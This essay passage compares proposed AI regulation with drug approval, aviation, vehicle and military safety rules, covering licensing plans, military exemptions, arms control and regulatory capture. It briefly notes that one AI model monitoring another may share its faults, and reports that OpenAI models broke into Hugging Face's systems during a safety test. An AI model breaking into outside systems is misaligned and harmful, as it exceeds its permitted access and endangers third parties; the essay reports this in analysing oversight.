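Aviation regulators can't test for such rare failures either, so they require designs that survive the failure of any single part. AI developers could likewise assume that a model is misaligned and show that their other safeguards would contain it. But developers commonly use one advanced AI model to monitor another, and two models with similar training may share faults, like flight computers running the same program.

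Testing an AI model can also put outsiders at risk, whereas a drug trial mainly endangers its volunteers. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test in July 2026.

### An FDA for AI?

These problems are relevant to proposals to approve AI models as the FDA approves drugs. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested licensing to the Senate in 2023, and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent body to grant the licences. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) describes several such plans. Most would require developers to get permission before releasing a risky model. OpenAI researchers suggested that developers might also need permission to develop one, because a model can leak or do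 harm inside the company that built it.

Requiring approval is attractive for AI for the same reason as for drugs, because the regulator can act before anyone gets hurt. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes introducing it gradually. Developers would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a structured argument that a run is acceptably safe, and eventually might need permission to start, as some hazardous biological experiments and rocket launches already do. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that such a system would be legally sound in the United States, and that contact with regulators at each stage would make unexpected dangers less likely to emerge after approval.

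Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell are more doubtful in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). A pill has a fixed formula, its side effects mostly affect only the patient, and one company is responsible for it. It is much harder to define the product when several companies train, modify and deploy a model. Harm from AI may also spread to people who never chose to use it, and nobody can estimate the odds of some of the worst outcomes. They don't reject approval altogether, and think better tests and experience with other kinds of regulation could overcome some of these difficulties.

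Guha and colleagues add that regulators can design a good test only if they know what the product is for. Crash tests imitate common accidents, but the developer of a general-purpose model doesn't know all the ways people will use it. Models also change often, so regulators would have to decide which updates need a new licence. The FDA had authorised 950 medical devices that use AI by August 2024, so approval can work for AI with a narrow purpose.

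Drug-style approval suits products whose failures are deadly and irreversible, which is what people fear from advanced AI, but it depends on trials that can detect those failures. Until such trials exist for AI, a regulator would have to either approve models on weak evidence or refuse nearly all of them. Requirements for strong security and limits on what a model can do would be easier to enforce, because inspectors can check those directly.

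The American government has ruled out a licensing system for now. In July 2026 Sriram Krishnan, the outgoing White House adviser on AI, said there would be no "FDA for AI" (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026). The following month the administration completed a voluntary framework that asks companies to show the government powerful new models before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The administration hadn't published it by September, CBS News found.

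### Armies and arms races

Governments often exempt their armed forces from civil safety rules. NHTSA's standards don't cover vehicles built to military specifications, the NRC doesn't license the navy's reactors, and the supersonic ban applies only to civil aircraft. Before the Gulf War, the FDA allowed the Pentagon to give troops unapproved drugs without their consent. The European Union's AI Act leaves out systems used only for military purposes.

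These exemptions rarely weakened the civil rules, because an army truck without airbags doesn't compete with Ford's cars for customers. But the same AI model can write software for a bank and plan a military operation. A government that wants the most capable model for its army has a reason to spare the company that builds it from the rules, which probably matter most for the most capable models. Krishnan also argued that heavy regulation could weaken America's lead over China, according to *Trump rejects 'FDA for AI'* (2026), whereas few people worried that airbag rules would weaken America in the Cold War.

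Still, armed forces do accept expensive safety measures when an accident would hurt their own side. After the submarine Thresher sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the US Navy introduced a strict programme for certifying its submarines' hulls and the systems that keep water out. It did so in the middle of an arms race, and it has not lost a submarine certified under the programme. An army that thought its AI might act against it would have a similar motive, but it would be difficult to convince the generals of the danger before an accident happened.

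Rival states have sometimes given up military capability together. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences under a treaty that lasted from 1972 to 2002, and each could watch the other's sites by satellite. The Soviet Union also signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972, but that treaty had no inspections, and the Soviets secretly built a huge weapons programme. Limits on AI would be harder to verify than limits on missile defences, but easier than a ban on biological weapons. A satellite can photograph a large data centre, but it can't show what the computers inside are training.

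### Little time to correct a mistake

Some older rules, such as those on airbags and drugs, took decades to get right. Carmakers and drug companies changed slowly enough for the rules to catch up, and people could still correct the rules after even the worst mistakes. An AI developer may release several generations of models while Congress debates one bill, and the worst AI accident might leave nobody able to fix the rules.

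The usual formula for valuing safety would justify paying a great deal to avoid an AI catastrophe. If a rule reduced each American's risk of dying in one by 1 in 10,000, it would be worth $1,160 per person, based on NHTSA's value of $11.6 million for a statistical life. For 340 million people, that comes to about $390 billion, without counting foreigners or future generations. But nobody can show that a particular rule would reduce the risk by that much. Also, the precedents show what industries have borne, which may be far less than what would be worth paying.

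Acting early has its own risks, because regulators can aim a rule at the wrong danger. Guha and colleagues recall that in 2010 some people feared that amateurs would use synthetic biology to create deadly viruses, but the disasters didn't come. They were writing about much weaker AI models than today's, but the risk of misjudging the danger remains.

The supersonic ban shows one way a regulator can act without knowing enough to set a limit. The FAA couldn't define an acceptable boom, so it banned all of them except on test flights, expecting that technology might one day solve the problem. A government could similarly forbid the most dangerous kinds of AI development until researchers can show how to do them safely. But a temporary ban can stay in place after the reasons for it are gone. The FAA proposed new noise limits for supersonic aircraft in 1990, withdrew them in 1994, and took another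 three decades to propose lifting the ban.

### What makes AI easier to regulate

Some of the differences favour coordination. OSHA had to write process safety rules for about 25,000 chemical plants, whereas only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, and they depend on chips that very few suppliers can make. Recalling an AI model can also be easier than recalling a car, because a developer that runs its model as an online service can withdraw it from all its customers in a day. (This doesn't apply to models whose weights anyone can download.)

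Unlike Ford's leaders in 1971, some AI executives, including Amodei and Altman, have asked for rules. Such requests are more convincing when the executives' companies also support specific bills. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits for the largest models, arguing that Congress should regulate such risks instead.

Having so few companies makes an agreement easier to reach, but it also makes the agreement look more like a cartel. American antitrust law forbids competitors to restrain trade together, even for a good cause. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring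 to delay pollution controls, and they settled the case.

An agreement among AI developers to delay better models could face a similar challenge, whatever its motive. The carmakers' 2016 pledge to install automatic brakes was less risky, because they promised to add something customers might want and made the promise to a regulator. The safest solution is a law, which competitors are generally allowed to lobby for together. If it orders every company to wait, they don't need an agreement with each other.

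Another objection to a law is that the leading companies may have designed it to protect themselves, which economists call regulatory capture. Guha and colleagues discuss the danger that licensing would strengthen incumbents, and AI's leaders could afford tests that a small rival couldn't. But a company's motive doesn't settle whether its proposal is good, so it is more useful to ask who bears the cost. If a rule costs the largest developers most and lets independent testers block their models, it probably wasn't designed to protect them. Capture would be a reasonable suspicion if the rule required an expensive licence for small, harmless models.

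Politicians can also capture a regulator. Nixon's aides had the airbag order suspended three days after Ford's visit. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had recently asked officials at the government's AI testing centre, an independent division of the Commerce Department, to report informally to a White House office. Developers would have less reason to accept a costly rule if they suspected that a rival with better political connections could avoid it.
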